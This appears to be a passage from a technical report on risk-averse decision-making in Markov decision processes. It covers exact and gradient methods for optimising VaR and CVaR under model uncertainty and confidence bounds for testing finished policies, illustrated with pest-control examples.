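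In the two-pest example, the pesticide works against both pests with probability 0.81, against only A or only B with probability 0.09 each, and against neither with probability 0.01. The program uses these probabilities as weights, and the models that fall short of the guarantee can have a total weight of at most 0.15. The 0.01 case and one of the 0.09 cases fit within this limit, but adding the other 0.09 case would exceed it. The harvest in that remaining case averages 5, so the program gives the correct guarantee of 5.

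Meraklı and Küçükyavuz (2019), in *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, also optimise the VaR of expected performance when costs and transition probabilities are uncertain. They apply their method to relief for slow-onset disasters. Steimle and colleagues report that all earlier exact methods for multiple models used mixed-integer programs and could solve only small problems.

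The size of the program is one reason. A pest problem with 51 states, 5 actions, 50 steps and 1,000 models needs 12,750 binary variables for the policy, 2.55 million value variables and 12.75 million big-M constraints. The number of possible policies is 5²⁵⁵⁰, which has more than 1,700 digits.

The constant M also makes the program slow to solve. A solver first allows fractions in place of yes-or-no variables, which gives an upper bound on the best y, and then splits the problem into cases until the fractions are gone. If M is 1,000 and no return exceeds 10, setting πₜ(s, a) to 0.99 loosens the constraint by 10. The bound is then too high to rule out many cases, so the solver has to work through a huge number of them.

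The program is also limited to deterministic policies without memory. Steimle and colleagues accept this limit because policies that use the history are harder to implement. In the example where exactly one of two pesticides works, a policy without memory can guarantee about 4.7 by alternating between them, compared with 9.5 for a farmer who remembers the first result.

### How many models to sample

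An exact solution for the sampled models can still overstate the return guaranteed under the posterior. With ten models and α = 0.05, no model's return may fall below y, so y is the lowest of the ten returns. For any one policy, the probability that all ten returns lie above the true 5th percentile is 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, and y is then too high. The farmer would need 59 models to bring this probability below 5%.

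Optimisation makes the error worse, because the solver picks the policy that looks best on the sample. Hoeffding's inequality and its extension to whole distributions, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, give a rough idea of the cost. For K candidate policies, the true probability of falling short exceeds the share in the sample by at most ε, for all policies at once and with 95% confidence, if the number of models is at least

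log(K/0.05) / (2ε²).

With ε = 0.02, this is about 3,700 models for a single policy fixed in advance, 12,400 for 1,024 policies and 5.1 million for the pest problem above. To guarantee α = 0.05, the farmer would also have to set the level in the program to 0.03. These sample sizes are worst-case bounds, and a smaller sample may well be enough. The farmer can check the chosen policy on a fresh sample of models with little computation.

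### Exact search for the best average

Most algorithms for multiple models maximise the average return instead of a percentile. *Multi-model Markov decision processes* (Steimle, Kaufman and Denton, 2021) introduced the multi-model MDP for fields such as medicine, where there are several competing data sources. Its case study on managing blood pressure and cholesterol accounts for conflicting published models of cardiovascular risk.

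Steimle and colleagues compare three exact methods. The first solves the full mixed-integer program with a commercial solver. The second, branch-and-cut, starts with only the policy variables and one variable for the return under each model. Whenever the solver finds a candidate policy, a forward pass computes that policy's occupancy measure under each model, which gives a linear upper bound on the returns of other policies. The solver adds these bounds one by one until they are tight enough.

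The third method, branch-and-bound over policies, uses dynamic programming to solve each model separately. It first finds the best policy for each model, which backward induction does quickly. The average of the resulting returns is an upper bound on the average return of any single policy. The algorithm then picks a state and step, creates one case for each action there, and solves every model again with that action fixed. It drops any case whose upper bound is below the return of the best complete policy found so far.

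Suppose a crop survives only if the farmer uses the right pesticide in both spring and summer. Under strain A, pesticide 1 is right and the harvest is worth 10. Under strain B, pesticide 2 is right and the harvest is worth 12. The strains are equally likely, and the farmer can't tell them apart. If the farmer could use a separate policy for each strain, the average harvest would be worth 11, which is an upper bound for any single policy. Using pesticide 1 in spring loses the crop under strain B, so the bound drops to 5. Using pesticide 2 in spring gives a bound of 6, which the farmer can achieve by using it again in summer. The search can therefore rule out pesticide 1 in spring without examining the summer decisions that would follow it.

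In the worst case, the running time grows linearly with the number of models but exponentially with the number of states times the number of steps. Even with 4 states, 3 actions and 15 steps, there are 3⁶⁰ (about 4 × 10²⁸) policies. On machine maintenance problems of various sizes, branch-and-bound clearly outperformed the other two methods and solved some that they could not. Steimle and colleagues also found that considering several models matters more when the models differ widely. If the models are similar, planning for the average model may be almost as good.

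*Policy Based Branch and Bound* (Ahluwalia, Steimle and Denton, 2021) applies the same idea to problems without a fixed end. The idea also extends to percentiles, because the best return under each model is at least as high as the return of any shared policy under that model. The VaR of these best returns is therefore an upper bound on the guarantee.

### Reweighting the models

For larger problems, the farmer has to settle for a good policy that may not be the best. The simplest method plans for the average model. A better one, WSU (Weight-Select-Update), works backwards in time, keeps a separate value for each model, and picks the action with the highest weighted average value across the models. Su and Petrik (2024) point out in *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming* that WSU uses the same model weights in every state, even though reaching a state is evidence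 about which model is correct.

Suppose the two strains are again equally likely, but strain A causes a heavy infestation in 90% of seasons and strain B in only 10%. The farmer sprays once, after seeing the infestation. Pesticide 1 earns 10 against strain A, pesticide 2 earns 12 against strain B, and the wrong pesticide earns nothing. WSU weights the strains equally, so pesticide 1 scores 5 and pesticide 2 scores 6. It therefore always uses pesticide 2 and earns 6 on average. But a heavy infestation with strain A has probability 0.45, and one with strain B only 0.05. Weighted by these probabilities, pesticide 1 scores 4.5 after a heavy infestation and pesticide 2 scores 0.6. Using pesticide 1 after a heavy infestation and pesticide 2 after a light one earns 9.9 on average.

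In general, these weights depend on the policy, because earlier actions affect which states the farmer reaches. Su and Petrik's algorithm, CADP (Coordinate Ascent Dynamic Programming), therefore repeats two passes:

1. A forward pass computes, for every step, state and model, the probability that the model is the true one and the current policy is in that state at that step.
2. A backward pass uses these probabilities as weights and picks the action with the highest weighted value in every state.

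CADP stops when the average return no longer improves. The return never drops from one round to the next, so if CADP starts from the WSU policy, its final policy is at least as good. CADP works because the return is linear in the actions at any one step when the actions at all other steps are fixed.

CADP can get stuck when two actions need to change together. In the example with spring and summer spraying, using pesticide 1 in both seasons earns 5 on average. If CADP starts from this policy, it stops there because changing only one of the two decisions loses the crop under both strains. It finds the policy that earns 6 immediately if it starts from the WSU policy instead.

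Su and Petrik tested the algorithms over 50 steps. They computed policies from one sample of models and evaluated them on another. Each result below is the average return, followed by the run time in minutes.

| Problem | States / actions / models | CADP | WSU | Average model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River swim | 20 / 2 / 100 | 204 (0.29) | 203 (0.08) | 201 (0.05) |
| Population | 51 / 5 / 1,000 | −361 (69.7) | −542 (33.7) | −704 (27.6) |
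| Population, fewer models | 51 / 5 / 100 | −1,067 (5.4) | −1,915 (0.95) | −2,147 (0.36) |
| Inventory | 20 / 11 / 100 | 323 (0.88) | 323 (0.45) | 323 (0.22) |

CADP does much better in the two population problems and makes little or no difference in the others. All three methods tied again on an HIV treatment problem with 4 states. Su and Petrik did not compute the exact optimum. Their upper limit is the average return of a planner who knows the true model, which is −168 in the larger population problem.

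They also tried two general solvers for problems with hidden information, which treat the identity of the model as hidden and can use the history. One took 68 minutes on river swim and the other took 712, and both found worse policies than CADP. Neither finished the population or inventory problems within 900 minutes. But Su and Petrik prove that in some problems the loss from ignoring the history grows in proportion to the number of steps, as in the example with two pesticides.

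CADP maximises the average return but gives no guarantee about percentiles. In the larger population problem, its returns averaged −361 with a standard deviation of 1,081, so the 5th percentile is probably far below the average. The method doesn't carry over directly to VaR because VaR is not linear in the actions of a single step. Su and Petrik leave risk-averse objectives to future work.

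## Can gradient search find a safe policy directly?

Gradient search can raise a policy's percentile or CVaR on problems far too large for an exact solver, but it usually finds only a local optimum. The farmer describes the policy with a list of numbers θ, such as the weights of a neural network. The search simulates whole seasons and changes θ a little in the direction that improves the objective. It can work without a Bellman equation because it doesn't require state values.

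### Learning from whole seasons

Let π_θ(a | s) be the probability that the policy takes action a in state s. The probability of a particular season is the product of the probabilities of its starting state, its actions and its transitions. Only the action probabilities depend on θ. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, whose gradient is

D = Σ ∇ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ),

where ∇ stands for the derivatives with respect to all the numbers in θ. Moving θ in the direction of D makes that season's actions more likely. For any function h of the return G,

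∇E[ h(G) ] = E[ h(G) · D ].

The farmer can estimate the right side by averaging over simulated seasons, without knowing the transition probabilities. When h(G) = G, the formula is the ordinary policy gradient. It also applies to the probability of missing a fixed target, because that probability is the mean of a variable that is 1 when the farmer misses the target and 0 otherwise.

### The gradient of a percentile

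Suppose the return has a continuous distribution. Let F(z) be the probability that it is at most z, and f(z) its density. The VaR, written ν here, satisfies F(ν) = α. When θ changes, ν has to move to keep this probability at α, so

∇F(ν) + f(ν) · ∇ν = 0, which gives ∇ν = −∇F(ν) / f(ν).

Here ∇F(ν) is the change in the probability of ending at or below ν while ν itself stays fixed. If a change in θ raises this probability by 0.01 and the density is 0.1 per thousand dollars, the VaR drops by about $100. The algorithm repeats five steps:

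1. Simulate N seasons with the current policy and sort their returns.
2. Take the return with rank αN, counting from the worst, as the estimate of ν.
3. Add up D over the seasons at or below ν and divide by N, which estimates ∇F(ν).
4. Estimate the density as the share of returns within a distance w of ν, divided by 2w.
5. Change θ by a small step times minus the ratio of these two estimates.

The density estimate is unstable. With 1,000 seasons, α = 0.05 and normal returns with a standard deviation of 1, about 21 returns lie within 0.1 of the VaR, so the estimate's typical error is 22%. Only about four lie within 0.02, and in 1.6% of rounds none do, so the farmer divides by zero. A wider window gives a steadier estimate but includes densities further from the VaR.

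If the VaR is the only objective, the farmer can leave out the density, because it is a single positive number that affects the length of the step but not its direction. In each round, the search then lowers the probability of ending at or below the current VaR and re-estimates the VaR, much like Xia and Pan's policy iteration.

This version can work even when the VaR has no useful gradient. On the two-crop farm, let p and q be the probabilities of planting the risky variety after an early 0 and an early 10, respectively. At α = 0.25, the VaR is 2 for every p below 5/6, so its gradient there is zero. But the probability of ending at or below 2 is 0.5 − 0.3p, which falls as p rises, so the search raises p until the VaR jumps. It then lowers q and reaches the policy that guarantees 10.

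### The gradient of CVaR

CVaR needs no density at all. At its best z, which is the VaR, the CVaR formula from the start of the report becomes ν − (1/α) · E( max(ν − G, 0) ). If ν rises slightly, the first term rises by the same amount. The second term cancels this exactly, because a share α of the seasons lies below ν. Only the effect of θ on the probabilities remains:

∇CVaR_α(G) = (1/α) · E[ (G − ν) · D · 1{G ≤ ν} ],

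where the last factor is 1 if G is at most ν and 0 otherwise. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, derived this formula and turned it into an algorithm:

1. Simulate N seasons, sort their returns and estimate ν as before.
2. For each season at or below ν, multiply D by G − ν.
3. Add up the results and divide by αN.
4. Move θ a small step in this direction and start again with new seasons.

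The weights G − ν are never positive, so the update makes the actions in bad seasons less likely, especially in the worst ones. Subtracting ν is essential because D doesn't average zero over the bad seasons. It does over all seasons, which is why an ordinary policy gradient can subtract any constant from the return. If all returns are positive and the farmer skips the subtraction, the update makes the actions that led to the worst seasons more likely. Tamar and colleagues give an example in which the resulting error is arbitrarily large.

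Estimating ν from the same seasons biases the gradient by an amount of order 1/√N. The algorithm still converges to a local optimum with probability 1 if the steps shrink at a suitable rate and the number of seasons per round keeps growing. One valid schedule uses (log i)⁴ seasons in round i, which is about 2,300 in round 1,000 and 36,000 in round 1,000,000.

Tamar and colleagues tested their method on Tetris, scoring 1 point for clearing one line and 16 for clearing four at once. They used α = 0.05 and 1,000 games per round. Their method produced a somewhat lower average score than an ordinary policy gradient but a higher CVaR. The resulting policy was less likely to leave deep gaps in the stack, which can earn many points when filled but raise the risk of losing early.

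### Percentiles as constraints

A farmer may prefer to maximise the average return while limiting the risk. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2018), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, developed gradient methods for this. With rewards in place of their costs, the percentile version is to maximise E(G) subject to Pr(G ≤ b) ≤ α, for a target b that the farmer chooses. They replace the constraint with a penalty:

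E(G) − λ · ( Pr(G ≤ b) − α ).

For a fixed λ, this is like fining the farmer λ for every season that ends at or below b. An ordinary policy gradient can maximise the return minus the fine without estimating a density or even the VaR, so a percentile is easier to handle as a constraint than as an objective. During training, λ slowly rises if more than a share α of the seasons end at or below b, and falls towards 0 if fewer do.

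For a constraint that the CVaR must be at least b, the search adjusts three quantities at different speeds:

- The level z moves fastest. It rises when less than a share α of the returns lies at or below it and falls when more does, so it settles at the current policy's VaR.
- The policy θ moves at a middle speed, along the ordinary gradient plus λ times the CVaR gradient.
- The penalty λ moves slowest. It rises while the estimated CVaR is below b and falls otherwise.

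The ratios between the step sizes shrink to zero, so each quantity eventually behaves as if the faster ones had already converged and the slower ones were fixed. Chow and colleagues use this to prove that the search converges with probability 1 to a locally optimal policy. The proof assumes that every season has a bounded length and that some policy satisfies the constraint with some margin.

The paper also gives actor-critic versions, which learn a value function on a state that includes the remaining goal and update the critic fastest. The proof for the CVaR versions requires the critic's error to vanish and the samples to follow the discounted occupancy measure. Samples from running the policy don't follow this measure, and the paper leaves that case open.

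In the first experiment, a buyer decides when to accept a price that doubles or halves at random. The constraint is either that the cost exceeds 3 with probability at most 0.05 or that its CVaR at α = 0.05 is at most 3.

| Method | Constraint | Average cost | CVaR of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | none | 1.177 | 4.464 |
| Policy gradient | CVaR | 1.997 | 2.000 |
| Policy gradient | percentile | 1.994 | 2.058 |
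| Actor-critic | none | 1.113 | 3.331 |
| Actor-critic | CVaR | 1.343 | 2.208 |
| Actor-critic | percentile | 1.817 | 4.006 |

All the constrained policies satisfy their own constraints. With a CVaR constraint, the policy gradient method's average cost is about 50% higher than the actor-critic method's, and its CVaR is a third below the limit. Chow and colleagues attribute such slack to local optima. The percentile constraint in the last row does little to limit the tail. The VaR of the cost is 2.3, well within the limit, but the CVaR is higher than without any constraint.

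These figures are weak evidence about how good the policies are. Under the printed cost formula, any purchase costs at least 5, which is incompatible with the averages in the table. If 5 is meant as a cap, a buyer who immediately accepts the starting price of 1 does better than all six policies, with no risk.

The second experiment chooses advertisements for returning website visitors, with a reward of 1 per click over 15 visits. The CVaR-constrained policy gradient has an average return of 0.287 and a reported CVaR of 0.126 at α = 0.05, just above the required 0.12. But one click is worth at least 0.75 after discounting, so at least 62% of visitors never click and the worst 5% must average 0. The reported figures would fit an average over the worst 95%, which is a poor measure of rare bad outcomes.

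### Too few useful seasons

At α = 0.05, only about 50 of 1,000 simulated seasons affect the CVaR gradient, though the other 950 take just as much computation to simulate. Seasons that go unusually well therefore do nothing to improve the policy, a problem that Greenberg and colleagues (2022) called blindness to success. If the worst seasons all have the same return, G − ν is zero for each of them and the gradient vanishes.

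One remedy is importance sampling, which simulates bad seasons more often than they occur and gives them correspondingly less weight. In a Tetris experiment with α = 0.01 and 200 games per round, only two games per round would normally contribute to the gradient estimate, and importance sampling more than doubled the speed of convergence. Greenberg and colleagues choose the simulated conditions in a similar way, but their method requires control over the simulator's randomness.

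Other methods change the rewards so that the search uses every season. Return capping (Mead and colleagues, 2025) maximises the average of min(G, ν*), where ν* is the VaR of the best CVaR policy. It spreads this capped return over the steps and needs a good estimate of ν* in advance.

Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, start from the fact that CVaR is the average of the VaRs at all levels from 0 to α. They maximise

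(1 − ω) · CVaR_α(G) + ω · (average of VaR_β(G) over β from 0 to α).

The two terms are equal, so the weight ω doesn't change the objective. It changes only how the algorithm estimates the gradient. For the CVaR term, they use the formula above. For the VaR term, they adapt the recursion that tracks the risk level, which can learn from every move in every run. Each round has four steps:

1. Draw a starting level β between 0 and α for each run, then simulate the run with a policy that sees only the state.
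2. Update β along the way. A second network estimates v(s, β), the β-quantile of the future return. After a reward r, the amount still needed is (v(s, β) − r)/γ, and the new β is the lowest level whose quantile in the next state reaches it.
3. Score each action β if r + γ·v(s′, u) reaches v(s, β), and β − 1 otherwise, averaging over random levels u. A positive average means that the action falls short less often than β allows.
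4. Change the policy along the weighted average of the two gradients, and train the quantile network on all the moves.

In practice, step 3 also involves looking several moves ahead. Luo and Delage tested the method with 20 runs per update, so the CVaR gradient alone uses two of them at α = 0.1 and four at α = 0.2. They repeated the training with ten random seeds and plotted the learning curves.

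The first test is a maze with a reward of −1 for each step and 10 for reaching the goal. The shortest path crosses a cell whose reward has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 30. At α = 0.1, the ordinary CVaR gradient never learned a sensible policy because the worst runs had nearly identical returns. Return capping achieved high returns but, even with the correct ν*, didn't settle on the longer, safe path for every seed. The combined method settled on the safe path quickly and consistently.

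The other two tests use α = 0.2. In LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft that lands on the right half of the ground receives an extra random reward with mean 0 and standard deviation 100. Only the combined method learned to land on the left almost every time, and it had the highest CVaR. In InvertedPendulum, balancing a pole too far to the right adds noise with a standard deviation of 10 at every step. The combined method learned quickly and avoided the noisy region. The ordinary CVaR gradient also avoided it but learned slowly, and return capping learned quickly but didn't reliably avoid it.

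In all three tests, the safe option gives up little or no average return, so the tests don't show how well the method handles harder trade-offs. It is also unknown whether the VaR part converges from an arbitrary starting policy. In the last two tests, Luo and Delage reduce ω to zero during training, so the final stage is an ordinary CVaR gradient search, with that method's convergence properties.

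### Getting stuck

More simulated seasons don't help if the search heads for the wrong optimum. On the two-crop farm at α = 0.5, the best CVaR is 4, with p = 1 and q = 0. Suppose the search starts at p = 0.2 and q = 0.6, where the CVaR is 1.8. Planting the risky variety more often after an early 0 adds some losses of 5 to the worst half of seasons. When the risky variety succeeds, the season leaves the worst half, but the one that replaces it is worth only 5. The gradient therefore pushes p down to 0. The gradient for q is zero because no season with an early 10 ends below the VaR. The search stops at a CVaR of 2.

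From p = q = 0.5, the same search raises p, lowers q and reaches 4. Trying several starting points is therefore sensible, though it can't prove that no better policy exists. Tamar and colleagues started from a policy they had partly trained for the average score, which saves time but may bias the search towards optima near that policy.

The choice of inputs can also rule out the best policy. If the farmer's policy takes only the field as input, p and q must be equal. The CVaR at α = 0.5 is then 2 for every value they share, so the gradient is zero everywhere. Adding the reward collected so far to the policy's inputs makes a CVaR of 4 possible again. Luo and Delage still use policies that take only the state as input, because policies that depend on the risk level are hard to learn reliably with neural networks.

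### Gradients over plausible models

So far the uncertainty was about luck, and changing the policy changed the probabilities of different returns. When the model is uncertain, changing θ changes the expected return ρ(π_θ, P) under each model but not the posterior over models. The CVaR gradient is therefore the average of ∇ρ(π_θ, P) over the worst α share of models. With 1,000 sampled models and α = 0.05, the farmer finds the 50 models with the lowest expected returns, averages their gradients and updates θ in that direction.

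In the earlier example, exactly one of two pesticides works, and γ = 0.9. A farmer who uses the first with probability 0.8 every season has an expected return of 8 if it works and 2 if the second does. The second pesticide works in all of the worst 5% of models, so gradient steps lower the probability of using the first until it reaches 0.5. Both returns are then 5, the most that a stationary policy can guarantee.

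The VaR gradient uses only models whose expected return equals the VaR. In a sample of 1,000, only the model ranked 50th meets this condition, and a small change in θ can replace it with a very different one. Averaging over several neighbouring models makes the gradient estimate steadier but introduces some bias.

*Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* (Wang, Lin and Zhou, 2025) extends the CVaR version to a class of coherent risk measures that includes most of the common ones. The class excludes VaR, which is not coherent. Like CVaR, each of these measures is a worst-case average under reweighted model probabilities. The algorithm finds the worst weights for the current policy, then uses them to average the models' gradients. The loss can be any convex function of the occupancy measure, including the ordinary expected cost.

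The gradient search provably converges to a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, with an error of order 1/√T + 1/√r after T rounds with r samples each. Halving both terms takes four times as many rounds and four times as many samples per round. A stationary point need not be the best policy, because even a convex loss is usually not convex in θ. In an extension that collects new data between planning rounds, the best policy under the posterior converges to the best policy for the true model.

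In large problems, the farmer also has to estimate each model's expected return by simulation. Suppose the true expected returns have a standard deviation of 1 across models, returns from single seasons under a given model have a standard deviation of 10, and the farmer simulates 100 seasons per model. The simulation error then also has a standard deviation of 1. The 5th percentile of the estimates lies 2.33 below the mean instead of 1.64, because some models look bad only through bad luck in the simulations. *Solving Bayesian Risk Optimization via Nested Stochastic Gradient Estimation* (2020) proves that a nested CVaR gradient estimator of this kind converges to the correct gradient as the number of models and the number of simulations per model both grow.

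Uncertain rewards are easier because the same simulated seasons work for every reward function. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed and colleagues, 2021) replaces Brown and colleagues' linear program with a policy gradient method that can use neural networks. The expected return is linear in the rewards, so for CVaR the farmer can average the 50 of 1,000 sampled reward functions that give the current policy the lowest expected return, then take an ordinary gradient step on that average. The worst 50 may change after each step, so the farmer must reselect them.

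### What a trained network guarantees

The convergence theorems describe what the search approaches if it runs forever, often with ever larger batches. They give no lower bound on the percentile achieved by the network the farmer has when training stops. A learning curve averaged over ten seeds is evidence that the training method tends to work, but the farmer will use only one of the ten networks.

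The CVaR estimates made during training are also unreliable. At α = 0.1, an estimate from 20 runs averages only the two lowest returns, so a farmer who saves the network with the highest estimate will often pick one that scored well by chance. Simulating new seasons with the network held fixed can give a valid statistical bound on its performance. The bound applies to the simulator, or to the posterior from which the farmer drew the models, and it holds for the real farm only to the extent that the simulator or posterior is accurate.

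## Can a finished policy be tested instead?

A farmer can test a finished policy without knowing whether it came from a neural network that got stuck in training or from a neighbour's advice. If a valid lower bound on its performance is high enough, the farmer can adopt the policy. Such a test can require a lot of data, especially if the data came from a different policy. Most tests bound the average return, and only a few bound a percentile.

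### One part of the data to search, another to test

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, turn this idea into an algorithm. The user chooses a required average return and a tolerated error rate δ. The algorithm then has four steps:

1. Put a fifth of the recorded episodes in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. Use the training set to pick a single candidate policy, by any method.
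3. Use the test set to compute a lower bound on the candidate's average return that holds with probability at least 1 − δ.
4. If the bound reaches the required return, output the candidate. Otherwise output "No Solution Found", and the farmer keeps the current policy.

The algorithm outputs a policy whose average return is below the requirement with probability at most δ. This is a frequentist guarantee and needs no prior. The risk level α used so far limits how many seasons may fall short, while the error rate δ limits how often the test may be wrong.

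The split between training and test sets matters because a search can select a policy that did well on the data by luck. If the farmer tests two bad policies on the same data, each passes with probability up to δ, so the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 2δ. With 100 bad policies, independent errors and δ = 0.05, that chance can reach 99.4%. The algorithm therefore lets the farmer compare any number of policies on the training set but test only one on the test set.

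Thomas and colleagues choose as their candidate the policy with the highest predicted return among those they expect to pass the later test. Russel and Petrik consider this kind of search the weak point of such methods, because finding the policy with the best bound is intractable. With few training episodes, the search also tends to pick a policy that looks excellent but fails the test. To prevent this, Thomas and colleagues can mix the candidate with the current policy, choosing the proportions by cross-validation. In an even mix, an action that the current policy takes with probability 0.4 has a probability between 0.2 and 0.7.

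The guarantee limits the chance that a bad policy passes to δ, but most of the policies that pass can still be bad. Suppose 1,000 farms each test one candidate at δ = 0.05, and only 10 of the candidates meet the requirement. Up to about 50 bad policies may pass, along with at most 10 good ones. A farmer whose search rarely finds good policies should therefore use a much smaller δ.

The risk of error also grows when the farmer repeats the procedure every few years. Thomas and colleagues stated that the probability of accepting at least one bad policy over k rounds is at most 2δ. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this bound to kδ. At δ = 0.05, the corrected bound reaches 100% after 20 rounds, so a farmer who wants a total error of at most 5% over 20 rounds has to use δ = 0.0025 in each.

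The same correction allows several candidates to be tested on one test set. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) tests up to L candidates in turn, each at level δ/L, and returns the first whose lower bound shows an improvement over the current policy. The bound assumes that the estimated improvement is approximately normal. Under that assumption, going from 1 candidate to 20 raises the deduction from 1.64 standard errors to 2.81, so it is reasonable to test a few extra candidates.

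### Fresh runs

The simplest way to test a candidate policy is with new runs of it. Suppose the farmer runs it for 59 independent seasons and uses the worst return as the bound. As with sampled models, this bound is above the true 5th percentile only if all 59 returns are, which has probability at most 0.95⁵⁹ = 0.0485. The worst return is therefore a lower bound on the aleatory VaR at α = 0.05, with 95% confidence. This holds for any distribution of returns, number of states or season length.

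The worst of 59 returns is a cautious bound because, for a continuous distribution, it lies at about the 1.7th percentile on average. With 93 runs the farmer can use the second-worst return instead, and with 1,000 runs the 39th-worst, which lies at the 3.9th percentile on average. The farmer has to choose the number of runs and the rank before looking at the results.

Fresh runs also give good bounds on the average return. For returns between 0 and 1, with 10,000 runs and δ = 0.05, the lower bound from Hoeffding's inequality is only 0.012 below the sample average.

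Testing a policy for 59 seasons on a real farm would take a lifetime. Using 59 farms in the same year doesn't help, because they share the same weather, so their returns aren't independent. The trial may also be too dangerous if the policy is bad.

Fresh runs are easier to get from a language model, which can answer thousands of test prompts in a day. Developers using human feedback can fit one model to ratings of helpfulness and another, called a cost model, to ratings of harm. They can then train the language model under a limit on average cost, test it on held-back prompts, and keep the earlier version if the new one fails. Passing the test limits only the average score from the cost model, which may itself misjudge harm. A low average can also hide rare harmful answers. To show with 95% confidence that at most one answer in 1,000 is harmful, the developers need 2,995 independent prompts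 with no harmful answers.

### Old records

Often the farmer has only records of seasons under a different policy. Importance sampling corrects for the difference by weighting each episode by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The transition probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel, which leaves the importance weight

w = Π π(aₜ | sₜ) / b(aₜ | sₜ),

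where π is the new policy and b is the one that collected the data. Episodes that are more likely under the new policy get a weight above 1. The average of w · G over the old episodes is an unbiased estimate of the new policy's average return, and computing it requires no model of the farm.

The weights can become very large. Suppose an episode has 10 steps with two actions each, the old policy chose each action with equal probability, and the new policy is deterministic. An episode gets weight 2¹⁰ = 1,024 if all ten actions match the new policy, and 0 otherwise. With returns between 0 and 1, the weighted returns range from 0 to 1,024. For 10,000 episodes, Hoeffding's deduction is about 12.5, which is more than the highest possible return, so the bound is useless. Reducing the deduction to 0.1 would take 157 million old episodes, compared with 150 fresh ones.

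Much of this loss comes from the inequality. About ten of the 10,000 episodes match the new policy completely, and those ten have the same distribution as fresh runs of it. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to them alone gives a deduction of 0.39, which is still large because the data contain very little information about the new policy.

Tests work better for candidate policies that stay close to the current one. If the candidate takes its preferred action with probability 0.6 instead of always, the largest weight is 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, and the deduction for 10,000 episodes is 0.08. Mixing the candidate with the current policy therefore makes it easier to test and less likely to overfit the training data.

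### Tighter bounds on the average

In Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, the main improvement is to cut off large weighted returns. Let X be an episode's weighted return and replace it with Y = min(X, c) for some limit c. This can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the average of Y is also one for the average of X. For n episodes the bound is

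mean(Y) − √( 2 · var(Y) · log(2/δ) / n ) − 7c · log(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

The bound no longer depends on the possible range of the weighted returns. It does depend on the limit c, but the term containing c shrinks in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n. A low c lowers the average, and a high c increases the amount subtracted from it, so Thomas and colleagues choose c using a twentieth of the data and compute the bound on the rest. The method requires returns that are never negative, which the farmer can ensure by rescaling them.

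In the example with 10 steps, suppose every season under the new policy returns exactly 0.5. With 10,000 episodes, the bound is still below zero whatever c the farmer chooses. With 100,000 episodes and c = 512, the bound is about 0.32, while the deduction in Hoeffding's bound is still 4.

Thomas and colleagues compared four bounds on mountain car, a standard simulation of an underpowered car on a hill. They used 100,000 episodes of up to 20 steps. The weighted returns averaged 0.191. The largest was about 316, but the largest possible value was over a billion.

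| Method | 95% lower bound on the average return |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein, which uses the sample variance | −129,703 |
| Anderson, which uses the whole sample distribution | 0.055 |
| Bernstein with cut-off | 0.154 |

They also tested a policy for choosing advertisements, using a simulator trained on data from a large company's website. The existing policy averaged 0.0765 clicks per visitor and the new one 0.086. After 2 million recorded visitors, the lower bound for the new policy was 0.077, just above the existing policy's average. After 3 million more, it was 0.0803. Collecting more data because the first bound was disappointing means testing twice, which could raise the total error rate from 5% to as much as 10%.

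Approximate bounds need much less data. Student's t-test treats the sample average as normally distributed, and the bootstrap estimates the distribution of the average by resampling the data. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm that relies on such an assumption "semi-safe". On mountain car, their policy improvement algorithm found better policies with 900 episodes when it used the cut-off bound, or 400 with mixing. When they ran the algorithm repeatedly and collected new data with each accepted policy, the bootstrap needed as few as 50 episodes. With all three bounds, the algorithm wrongly accepted a policy in fewer than 0.6% of cases on mountain car, against an allowed 5%, and never in the other two test problems.

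These error rates are low partly because weighted returns have a long upper tail. Most samples miss the rare huge values, so the sample average is usually too low, which is safe for a lower bound. In later rounds, the repeated runs also reused test episodes that had already influenced which policies the algorithm tried. The exact guarantee therefore holds only until the first change of policy, even with the cut-off bound.

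*Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) uses a bootstrap test for self-driving cars. The car adopts a new policy if the lower bound on that policy's performance exceeds the estimated performance of the current one, then repeats the process. The paper concludes that performance can be expected to rise steadily. But the method doesn't guarantee that performance never drops, because the bootstrap is approximate, the current policy's performance is only estimated, and errors accumulate over the rounds.

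### A percentile from old records

The tests on old records so far all concern the average return. To test a percentile instead, the farmer can score each season 1 if its return reaches a target y and 0 otherwise. The average score is then the probability of reaching y. If the lower bound on this probability is at least 0.95, the 5th percentile of the return is at least y.

Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, bound the whole distribution at once, so the farmer doesn't have to choose a target in advance. They estimate the probability that the new policy's return is at most z by

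F(z) ≈ (1/n) · Σ wᵢ · 1{Gᵢ ≤ z},

where the last factor is 1 if episode i returned at most z and 0 otherwise. For any fixed z, this is an average, so the bounds for averages apply. Chandak and colleagues compute upper and lower limits at several values of z and divide δ among them. Because F never decreases, an upper limit at one z also holds for every smaller z, and a lower limit for every larger z. Together the limits form a band that contains the entire true curve with probability at least 1 − δ.

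Suppose the upper limits are 0.02 at a return of 0.2, 0.04 at 0.3 and 0.09 at 0.4. The policy then guarantees 0.3 at α = 0.05 and 0.4 at α = 0.1. Both guarantees and the bounds on the mean and CVaR from the same band hold simultaneously, so the farmer can look at all of them without increasing the error rate.

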